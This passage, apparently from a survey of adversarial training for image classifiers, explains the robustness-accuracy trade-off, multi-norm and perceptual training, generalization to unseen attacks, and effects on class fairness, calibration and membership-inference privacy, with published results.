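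Building this classifier requires every image that could belong to each class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which correctly classifies only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, according to *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The theorem therefore proves that a good classifier exists, but not that it can be learned from 50,000 training images.

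The distance test is also too easy to pass in high dimensions. Data from the model of Tsipras and colleagues would pass it, although accuracy and robustness conflict in that model. In the example with 10,000 weak features, two examples from different classes are close enough to fail the test only if they differ by at most 0.12 in every feature. The probability of such a small difference is about 7% for one weak feature and 0.07 to the power of 10,000 for all of them, so no sample of realistic size would contain such a pair. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on finite datasets don't establish that the underlying distributions are separated.

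On CIFAR-10, a network trained with PGD classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. An ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. Nearly all of the robust network's extra errors on clean images were therefore on ones it had not seen in training. *Robust Alignment* describes a common explanation, that adversarial training produces a more complicated decision boundary, which generalizes less well.

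Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. Adding it to TRADES at β = 6 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. Adding it to PGD training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

### How finite data can produce the gap

Adding correctly labelled perturbed examples to a small dataset can make a model worse on clean data, even when a perfect model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show this with linear regression on three features in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The true output is a weighted sum of the features, and when several sets of weights fit the data, training picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

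Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and training yields the smallest weights that fit the data. If the only example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1, the learned weights are (0, 0, 1), which wrongly give the first feature no weight. Adding the example (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, changes them to (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first weight but introduces an equal error in the second. If the average squared sizes of the first two features are λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, it rises from 1 to 2.5, although the added example was correct. The harm disappears once the examples cover every direction, because only the true weights then fit them all.

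On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they added labelled data, as this explanation predicts. But Tsipras and colleagues found, most clearly on MNIST, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when data was scarce and reduced it when data was plentiful. Both findings are consistent with a 2020 proof by Min and colleagues. As Raghunathan and colleagues describe it, the proof shows that the gap can first grow and then shrink with more data when perturbations are small, but persists even with infinite data when they are large enough to change the true label.

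Dong and colleagues found that large networks can fit even randomly labelled images under attack. This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran's 2019 proposal, discussed in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), that the model may be too simple to be both accurate and robust. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and stresses the amount of training data.

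Progress since 2020 supports the finite-data explanation for much of the gap. Training on generated images and using better networks raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 10 points. This could not have happened if the earlier networks had already been at an unavoidable limit. A smaller unavoidable loss of accuracy may remain at a perturbation budget of 8/255, because Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks within this budget sometimes turn a picture into a convincing picture of another class.

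### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, lets developers choose a balance between the two accuracies through β, but each new choice requires training another network. Bai, Anderson and colleagues instead combine two finished networks. For each class i, the mixture's probability is

(1 − α)·pᵢ(ordinary) + α·pᵢ(robust), with α between ½ and 1.

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose α = 0.6 and the robust network misclassifies a clean image, giving the wrong class a probability of 0.45 and the right one 0.35. If the ordinary network gives the right class a probability of 1, the mixture gives it 0.4 + 0.21 = 0.61 and the wrong class only 0.27, so the mixture classifies the image correctly.

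Under attack, the ordinary network may give the wrong class a probability of 1. If the robust network gives 0.85 to the right class and 0.10 to the wrong one, the mixture gives them 0.51 and 0.46, so the prediction is still right. If the robust network gives 0.70 and 0.20, the mixture gives 0.42 and 0.52, and the attack succeeds. The mixture will always withstand an attack if the robust network still ranks the right class first, with a probability at least (1 − α)/α above the next highest, which is ⅔ for α = 0.6. The mixture can therefore misclassify attacked images that the robust network gets right by a smaller margin.

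MixedNUTS reduces this loss by widening the difference in confidence. It standardizes the robust network's logits, adds a constant c, and applies the smooth activation function GELU, which pushes low values towards zero. It then raises the results to a power and multiplies them by a scale factor. With a power of 2, values of 3 and 1 become 9 and 1, while values of 1.2 and 1 become 1.44 and 1, so large gaps grow far more than small ones. The method searches 512 settings of c, the power and the scale factor, and calculates the best α for each, without further training either network.

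On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best robust model without mixing, and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. Among the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison, it came closest to the best ordinary network in clean accuracy, 4.27 points behind. But it needs two networks for every prediction. It also gives the ordinary network's top class a probability of exactly 1, which removes that network's gradients. Bai, Zhou and colleagues had to design their own attacks to get around this, and the robust accuracy could be overstated if those attacks are too weak.

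The 2023 method, adaptive smoothing, adds a third network that detects signs of an attack and sets α separately for each input. On CIFAR-100, it reached 85.21% clean accuracy, about 10 points higher than any model then on the leaderboard, and 38.72% robust accuracy. However, attackers can also target the third network. Earlier attacks had defeated similar detectors by fooling the detector and the classifier together, and Bai, Anderson and colleagues note that detectors may miss kinds of attack absent from their training. Their mathematical guarantee covers only a fixed α.

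### Other attempts to close the gap

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) perturb only the less important parts of each training image, so the network can keep using fragile but informative details of the object. A person can mark the important parts, or an adversarially trained network can identify them as the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of its total gradient. The rest is ordinary PGD training. They report higher clean accuracy with a high degree of robustness, and the largest robustness gains at small perturbation budgets.

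The drawback is that real attackers can change the important pixels too, and the network never trains against that. An earlier method, pixel-reweighted adversarial training, instead reduces the budget outside the important regions. Both methods weaken the training attack overall, which by itself tends to raise clean accuracy, as Tsipras and colleagues showed by experimenting with different budgets.

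*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) attributes part of the trade-off to a network's last layer, which usually scores each class by multiplying the network's internal features by a list of weights. Wang compares this with scoring by distance to a typical example of the class. Suppose one vector of length 1 serves as both the weights and the typical example, the features have length 10, and the product of the two is 1. Changing the features by 0.5 along the class vector raises the product by 50% but changes the distance, which is 9.95, by at most 5%. Wang argues that lower sensitivity protects against attacks but also blurs real differences between classes.

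The network predicts by comparing scores between classes, though, so relative changes in a single score don't determine the prediction. Choosing the nearest class vector w is the same as choosing the highest value of z·w − ½‖w‖², where z is the feature vector. A distance-based layer is therefore a linear layer with a constant of −½‖w‖² for each class. Any difference in robustness would have to come from how the two layers shape the features during training. Wang's final method combines both kinds of scoring and, by Wang's account, obstructs gradients, so testing it requires specially designed attacks.

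With large amounts of unlabelled data, robust self-training narrows the gap in clean accuracy without a second network at prediction time. Raghunathan and colleagues used it to raise a PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, but ordinary self-training on the same data reached 96.4%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still described the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle.

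### Perturbations that raise clean accuracy

A defence has to use the perturbation budget in its threat model, even if that lowers clean accuracy. When the aim is clean accuracy, developers can choose whatever perturbation size works best on held-out clean data, and a weak attack is good enough. The perturbations then act as a regularizer, a constraint that discourages a model from fitting accidental details of its training set. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 raised clean accuracy from 99.31% to 99.41%, while a budget of 2.5 lowered it to 97.79%.

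Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues described in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

max_{‖r‖₂≤ε} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)).

TRADES later used the same divergence as a defence. The penalty needs no label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, so the search uses curvature instead. For a small perturbation r, the divergence is about ½rᵀHr, where H is a matrix of second derivatives, and the most harmful direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

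The method approximates this direction by taking a tiny random step d and computing the gradient there, which is close to Hd. If H is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a step with equal components in both gives a gradient ten times as large in the first. The method then rescales this gradient to length ε and uses it as the perturbation. One such step is usually enough. On MNIST, the method lowered the error rate from 1.11% to 0.64%.

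AdvProp, from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), trains on clean and adversarial images together but normalizes them separately. Batch normalization rescales activations using their mean and spread. If an activation averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, a shared mean of 1 is wrong for both. AdvProp therefore gives adversarial images their own normalization layers and shares all other weights between the two kinds of image. After training, developers discard the adversarial layers and use the ones for clean images.

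AdvProp, using perturbations of at most 4/255, raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a strong network at the time, by 0.7 points. A larger version of the network reached 85.5%, then a record for training without extra data. The best ordinary ImageNet accuracy has since risen to 91.0%. Mixing clean images into each batch is not enough to produce such gains. When Tsipras and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with shared normalization, clean accuracy fell from 92.20% to 90.13%.

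For text, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) proposed *FreeLB*, which perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. It takes several gradient steps on the embeddings and averages the weight gradients from all of them into one update, so each step's computation also helps train the model. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it raised the average score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the stronger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any actual word, so the perturbation budget doesn't describe changes someone could make by typing, and better test scores aren't evidence that a model resists hostile text.

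The same penalty can have the opposite effect on accuracy at a perturbation budget chosen for defence. Raghunathan and colleagues compared several defences at 8/255, including an extension of virtual adversarial training that applies only a consistency penalty to unlabelled images. This extension reached 56.5% robust and 83.2% clean accuracy, while TRADES without the unlabelled images reached 55.4% and 84.0%.

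The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. In the same study, an ordinary network scored 94.6% on clean images but only 0.2% when an attacker could rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about 10% of their width. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised these figures to 95.0% and 73.9%. Photographs naturally vary in angle and position, so training against these changes also prepares a network for clean images it has not seen.

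## Robustness to attacks that were not trained on

Training on rotated and shifted images protects against rotation and shifting, but an attacker may use an attack that the developers did not train on. The attacker might search the same set of allowed changes more thoroughly, measure the size of changes with a different norm, allow larger changes, or make another kind of change, such as recolouring the image. Robustness carries over well to more thorough searches, unevenly to other norms, and poorly to most other kinds of change.

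### Stronger searches in the same set

The min-max objective covers every perturbation in the allowed set, so in principle how an attacker finds one doesn't matter. Measurements on established models support this. When Scionis and colleagues tripled the computation for their ℓ∞ attacks, from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on 20 CIFAR-10 models and at most 0.6 points on 10 ImageNet models. The attack method does matter for networks with catastrophic overfitting or masked gradients.

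### Why norms protect different directions

A network that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 also resists every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to 8/255, because no single pixel value can change by more than the total length. But the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times as large, and adversarial training against the ℓ∞ perturbations does not guarantee resistance to perturbations within that budget that change any pixel value by more than 8/255.

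Suppose an input has 100 values. One attacker can change each value by up to 1, so the allowed changes form an ℓ∞ ball. Another can make any change with an ℓ2 length of up to 5, which gives an ℓ2 ball of almost the same volume. The ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 5, but if it changes all 100 values equally, it can change each by only 0.5.

Suppose a classifier uses only the first value, which is 3, and makes an error if it drops below zero. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower this value only to 2, but the ℓ2 attacker can lower it to −2 and cause an error. Another classifier uses the sum of all the values, which is 60, and makes an error if the sum drops below zero. The ℓ2 attacker can lower the sum only to 10, but the ℓ∞ attacker can lower it to −40 and cause an error.

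The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, allows even more concentrated attacks. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12 lets an attacker move 12 values all the way from 0 to 1, or change all 3,072 values by about 1/255 each. Scionis and colleagues give these AutoAttack accuracies for four CIFAR-10 networks at the usual budgets:

| Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (ResNet-18) | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
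| ℓ2 (ResNet-18) | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks is also quite robust to ℓ2 attacks but has almost no robustness to ℓ1 attacks. Newer networks have the same weakness. One with 67.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks had 11.3% under ℓ1 attacks. The network trained only against ℓ2 attacks beats the one trained against all three norms in every column, although differences in training data and network design may explain part of its lead.

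A change in network design can improve robustness to untrained attacks much more than robustness to the trained one. Singh and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks only against ℓ∞ attacks. Adding a convolutional stem to a small ConvNeXt raised its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks only from 48.6% to 49.5%, but raised it from 38.0% to 48.4% under ℓ2 attacks and from 14.9% to 24.5% under ℓ1 attacks.

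### A proof that two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one type of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. They used the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which one strong feature equals the label y with probability p and many weak features have an average of ηy. One attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, and the other has an ℓ1 budget of 2. The conflict arises as follows:

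1. The ℓ∞ attacker takes an example of class +1 and lowers every weak feature by 2η. The weak features now look like those of class −1, while the strong feature is still +1 with probability p.
2. The ℓ1 attacker takes an example of class −1 and spends the whole budget on flipping the strong feature. That feature is now +1 with probability p, and the weak features still look like those of class −1.
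3. The two attacked examples have the same distribution, so any classifier assigns them to class +1 equally often. Whenever that answer is right for one, it is wrong for the other.
4. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the error rates under the two attacks average at least ½. A classifier that always gives the same answer does as well.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ noise and rotation, where the rotation attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones.

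The conflict is much milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained one CIFAR-10 network per attack, with budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. The networks reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against the attacks they were trained on, so a single network that matched both could withstand both attacks on at most 66.2% of images. Their best single network withstood both on 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

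Results were worse on MNIST, which is usually the easier dataset. A network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks had only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops small ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can still push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient-based attacks used in training never found those changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero.

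### Training on several perturbation types

Union accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack on a list. The "max" strategy matches this measure by training on whichever attack causes the highest loss for each image. The "average" strategy trains on all the attacks equally. Both run every attack on every image, so the computation they need grows with the length of the list. Picking one attack at random for each training step takes less computation. The MSD method in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* instead builds a single perturbation, choosing the most harmful norm at each gradient step.

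Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, work with only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, because the ℓ2 ball at the usual budget lies mostly within the convex hull of the other two. RAMP trains on the worse of the two perturbed images. If the network classifies the ℓ∞ version correctly, a divergence penalty also pulls its prediction on the ℓ1 version towards that answer. RAMP then mixes in the parts of an ordinary training update that point in a similar direction to the adversarial one, layer by layer. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12:

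| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of three | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

In every row, the union accuracy is within 2 points of the ℓ∞ accuracy, so nearly all the images that a model classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack are also classified correctly under the others. RAMP's lead over the max strategy is about as large as the variation between runs. On ImageNet, a small transformer reached a union accuracy of 29.1% with RAMP, compared with 23.4% with a method that picks ℓ∞ or ℓ1 at random. Jiang and Singh did not run the max strategy on ImageNet.

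High union accuracy doesn't protect a network against attackers who combine perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ noise and rotation. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one of them, but 56.0% when the attacker combined weaker versions of both. Developers can add new attacks to training as they discover them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) points to continual robust training, which adapts a model to new attacks without rebuilding it each time.

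### Perceptual adversarial training

Any list of attacks leaves some out. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore tried to train against every change that people can't see. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximate it with LPIPS, a distance based on how differently a neural network responds to two images. Let φ(x) be the network's internal activations for an image x, rescaled so that no layer dominates because of its size. The distance is then

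d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

and training minimizes the highest loss over all images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Projecting onto this set is difficult, so the training attack subtracts a penalty from its objective when the distance exceeds ε.

The method assumes that LPIPS distance tracks human judgement. To test this, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original image and an altered one for a second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. The share of "different" answers correlated with the average LPIPS distance at 0.94. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare the visibility of whole attacks, but weaker evidence that it is right for any single image, because the correlation is between averages.

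They then tested CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks bounded by 8/255, ℓ2 attacks bounded by 1, a spatial attack that slightly warps the image, and a recolouring attack. Of the two perceptual versions, one measures distance with the classifier itself and the other with AlexNet, an older image classifier.

| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
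| ℓ∞ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Max over all four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

Perceptual training matched or beat the max strategy on the union of the four attacks without training on any of them, and took a quarter of the time. Its ℓ∞ accuracy was about 20 points lower than that of ordinary ℓ∞ training, and the AlexNet version also lost 15 points of clean accuracy. Neither network was robust within the set it was meant to cover. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of the AlexNet version to 9.8%, and that of the best network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet to 2.4%.

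### Rejecting uncertain inputs

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, lets a classifier decline to answer. For a perturbed image, the training target mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all classes. The true label's weight is (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ, where δ is the perturbation, ε is its maximum size and ρ is a constant. With ρ = 10 and ten classes, a perturbation of a quarter of the maximum size gives the true label a weight of 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06, so the target probability of the correct class is about 0.15. At the maximum size it is 0.10, the same as for every other class.

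The network thus learns to lower its confidence as an image moves away from real data. The hope is that its confidence stays low farther out and under other norms, so that a threshold rejects attacks it never trained on. Scionis and colleagues measured 0% accuracy for one of these networks under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, but they counted every prediction, including those the threshold would reject. Their result therefore doesn't test the full defence. It does show that all the defence's protection comes from rejection, so an attacker who only wants the system to refuse an image can still succeed.

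### How well the trained attack predicts the rest

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust models on 23 dataset shifts and six unseen attacks. The dataset shifts keep the attack used in training but change the images, using newly collected test sets and 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The unseen attacks are one with a larger budget, one with a different norm, recolouring, spatial warping and two perceptual attacks. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points under each of the two kinds of change. For ℓ2 models, it fell by an average of 20 points under the dataset shifts and 42 under the unseen attacks. The top-ranked ℓ∞ model fell from 70.7% to 44.4% under the dataset shifts and to 35.8% under the unseen attacks.

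Robustness to the trained attack predicts some of these results well. Under most dataset shifts, a linear fit explains more than 90% of the variation between models. Li and colleagues note that RobustBench had earlier found such a trend for only three shifts, using 39 models. For larger budgets and other norms, the fit explains more than 70%, but the only other norm tested on ℓ∞ models was ℓ2, so this result doesn't cover their collapse under ℓ1 attacks. Recolouring is also fairly predictable. For spatial warping and the stronger perceptual attack, the fit explains almost nothing on CIFAR-10, so years of progress at 8/255 are little evidence of progress against them.

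Even where the trend is strong, only part of the gain carries over. On ImageNet, 10 more points of ordinary robust accuracy bring only about 1 more point in fog. If the linear trends held, a CIFAR-10 model with 100% accuracy under the trained ℓ∞ attack would score about 66% under the dataset shifts and 52% under the unseen attacks. These figures are long extrapolations, since no model is close to 100%, and they hold only if future methods resemble past ones.

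Some methods already do better than the trend. Perceptual training combined with variation regularization, which limits how much a network's features vary under attack, averaged 55.0% on the four attacks outside the usual norms, compared with 19.1% for PGD training. But two of those four are perceptual attacks, so they were not really new to this method, and its accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ attack was only 29.4%. Hypersphere embedding, which rescales features and weights to a fixed length, ranked 70th on the trained attack but third overall. Li and colleagues ran the unseen attacks in standard configurations, so adaptive attacks might reduce that advantage.

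OODRobustBench still covers only a small sample of possible attacks. It leaves out those in ImageNet-UA because they take too much computation to run. ImageNet-UA is a 2023 benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues with 18 attacks other than the usual norm-bounded ones. Similar problems appear in malware detection, where *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training against either of two attacks did not reliably protect against the other.

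Natural changes such as bad weather need a different defence from deliberate attacks. Jiang and Singh tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on ordinary corruptions and on six unseen attacks, including fog and snow patterns optimized to cause errors. A method designed for corruptions had 91.1% accuracy on the corrupted images but 0% on the attacks, where an image counted as correct only if the classifier got it right under all six. On the same two measures, ℓ∞ adversarial training scored 73.4% and 19.1%, and RAMP scored 75.5% and 26.1%.

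## Effects on fairness, calibration, privacy and learned features

Adversarial training also affects which classes a network gets wrong, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how much it reveals about its training data, and which patterns it relies on. Some of these effects follow from robustness itself. Others come from overfitting or lower clean accuracy, so better training can reduce them.

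### Unequal losses between classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained against PGD at 8/255. They used CIFAR-10, which has equally many images of every class. These are the error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes:

| Class | Ordinary training, clean images | PGD training, clean images | PGD training, under attack |
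|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars, but the error rate roughly triples for both. Much of the wider accuracy gap between the two classes could therefore be a side effect of lower overall accuracy.

Xu and colleagues argue that robustness also directly widens the gap. They prove this for two equally common classes with normal distributions of different spreads. In a one-dimensional example, class −1 has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and class +1 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the lowest average error is −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of class −1 and 3.0% of class +1.

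An attacker with a budget of 1 can move every example 1 unit towards the other class, so the robust classifier has to separate means of −2 and 2. At the old threshold, the attacked error rates would be 11% for the compact class and 8% for the spread-out one. Moving the threshold to −0.34 changes these to 5% and 12%, which lowers the average because the compact class has more examples near the boundary. On clean data, the new threshold misclassifies 0.4% of the compact class and 4.7% of the spread-out one. The average clean error rises by less than half a point, but the gap between the classes more than doubles. More data would not narrow the gap, because the threshold is already the best one for the robust objective.

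The proof covers only linear classifiers and this kind of data. For real images, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes the gaps at least partly to classes that have similar features, which fits the poor results for cats and dogs. The problem also occurs on larger datasets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) studied 326 ImageNet models and found that accuracy and confidence varied significantly more across classes in adversarially trained models than in their ordinary counterparts.

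Xu and colleagues' remedy checks each class's errors on held-out images during training. If a class does worse than average by more than a set margin, such as 5 points, the method gives it more weight in the loss, raises its perturbation budget to as much as 16/255, or does both. Reweighting alone lowered the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 22.5%. Combining the two lowered the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5% but raised average clean error from 15.5% to 17.0%.

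Reweighting has a limited effect on robustness because it can exchange one kind of error for another. When Xu and colleagues put more weight on keeping predictions for deer stable under attack, fewer of those predictions changed, but the network misclassified more clean deer. Training with a larger perturbation budget for deer also made the predictions more stable, without increasing errors on clean deer.

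*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports that reweighting classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness, but the combined method of Xu and colleagues reduced average clean error on SVHN from 9.4% to 7.7%. They tested only with PGD, and even their best model misclassifies about 70% of attacked images in its worst CIFAR-10 class. *GF-Score* (2026) reports that researchers have since tried adapting the attack strength to each class and using distributionally robust optimization, and it lists further attempts from 2025 and 2026.

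### Confidence and accuracy

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives its top class, matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) found that adversarial training generally reduces this, and that a robust network's confidence can help reject wrong predictions on both clean and attacked images. However, Hesse and colleagues observed a trend towards higher calibration error after adversarial training. They note that the earlier evidence of better calibration came from ResNets, while their study covers a wider range of designs.

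Both findings can hold at once, because calibration error counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. Suppose that in every group, an ordinary network has 80% accuracy and 85% confidence, while a robust one has 65% accuracy and 50% confidence. The robust network is underconfident, but its calibration error is 15 points, compared with 5 for the overconfident ordinary network.

Adversarial training could plausibly cause such underconfidence on clean images because it fits the network's confidence to attacked images, which are harder to classify. The same network could still be overconfident on shifted images, such as photographs taken in fog, or under an unfamiliar attack, if its accuracy falls below its confidence.

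An ordinary network tends to be worst calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack, according to *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Calibration error was close to zero on the most robust images. The pattern was less clear on ImageNet, where calibration was relatively good on the least robust images.

Calibration and robustness are nevertheless separate properties. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T, which changes the confidence but never the prediction. With two classes, logits of (2, 0) give a confidence of 88%, and T = 2 reduces it to 73%. Developers can therefore correct average over- or underconfidence after training without changing true robust accuracy, so a robust model doesn't have to be poorly calibrated.

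Extreme confidence can distort measured robust accuracy, though, as in the earlier example of logits 1,000 times too large. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that some adversarial training methods make models appear more robust than they are in this way. For overconfident models, choosing T on held-out data before attacking was enough to reveal a significant drop in robustness. This worked less well for underconfident models, which need a T between 0 and 1.

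### Revealing who was in the training data

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, correctly identifying a person's record as training data reveals that they were a patient there. Tests usually draw half the examples from the training set, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

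Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, guessed that an image was in the training set if the model's confidence in the correct class exceeded a threshold. On CIFAR-10, these guesses were right 57.43% of the time for an ordinary network and 74.89% for a PGD-trained one. Measuring the confidence on a perturbed copy of the image raised the accuracy for the PGD-trained network to 75.67%. For a network trained with TRADES, the highest accuracy was 67.08%.

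Overfitting explains most of this increase. An even simpler attack guesses "member" whenever the model classifies the image correctly. Its accuracy is

½ + ½(training accuracy − test accuracy),

and *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) shows more generally that a large gap between training and test performance leaks membership. The ordinary network had 100% training and 95.01% test accuracy, so this attack would be right 52.5% of the time. Under attack, the PGD-trained network classified 96.08% of training images correctly but only 46.61% of test images. Guessing "member" whenever an image survives the attack would therefore be right 74.7% of the time, almost as often as the best attack that Song and colleagues ran. The formula explains less at small budgets. At 2/255 it gives 58.9%, while the measured figure was 66.54%.

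Reducing the gap in robust accuracy can improve both privacy and robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes the logits of clean and perturbed images follow similar distributions. The gap shrank from 29 points to 3, and the membership attack's accuracy fell from 64.49% to 51.49%. Robust test accuracy rose from 68.06% to 78.65%, but clean test accuracy fell by 4 points. Song and colleagues left open whether privacy and robustness conflict in principle.

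Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that the effect can be in either direction. In a model with normally distributed features that average μ or −μ depending on the class, adversarial training with a budget below μ increases the gap between training and test loss once there is enough data, while a budget of exactly 2μ reduces the gap for every training-set size. Such a large budget lets the attacker make one class look like the other, as Hayes acknowledges, so this isn't a realistic defence. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments, robust networks at 8/255 also leaked less than ordinary ones when the training set had only 200 to 500 images, though they leaked more with larger sets.

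An attack's average accuracy can hide serious leaks, because the attacker may identify a few people with near certainty. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) trains many comparison models, some with a given example and some without, and adjusts its decision to that example. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) reports that this adjustment greatly improves membership inference. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) used LiRA on PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks and identified 20.29% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. Their main results include no network trained without adversarial training, so they don't show whether adversarial training caused the leak.

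Differential privacy limits how much any single example can influence a model, typically by capping each example's gradient and adding noise. Here it lowered the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 81.34% to 38.64%. Luo and Li instead penalized differences in loss between the images in a batch, which discourages the network from memorizing hard images. This reduced the share of identified members to 12.39% and lowered clean and robust accuracy by about 1 point each. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise finds that LiRA loses much of its advantage against models trained to limit overfitting.

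### Reconstructing what a model has learned

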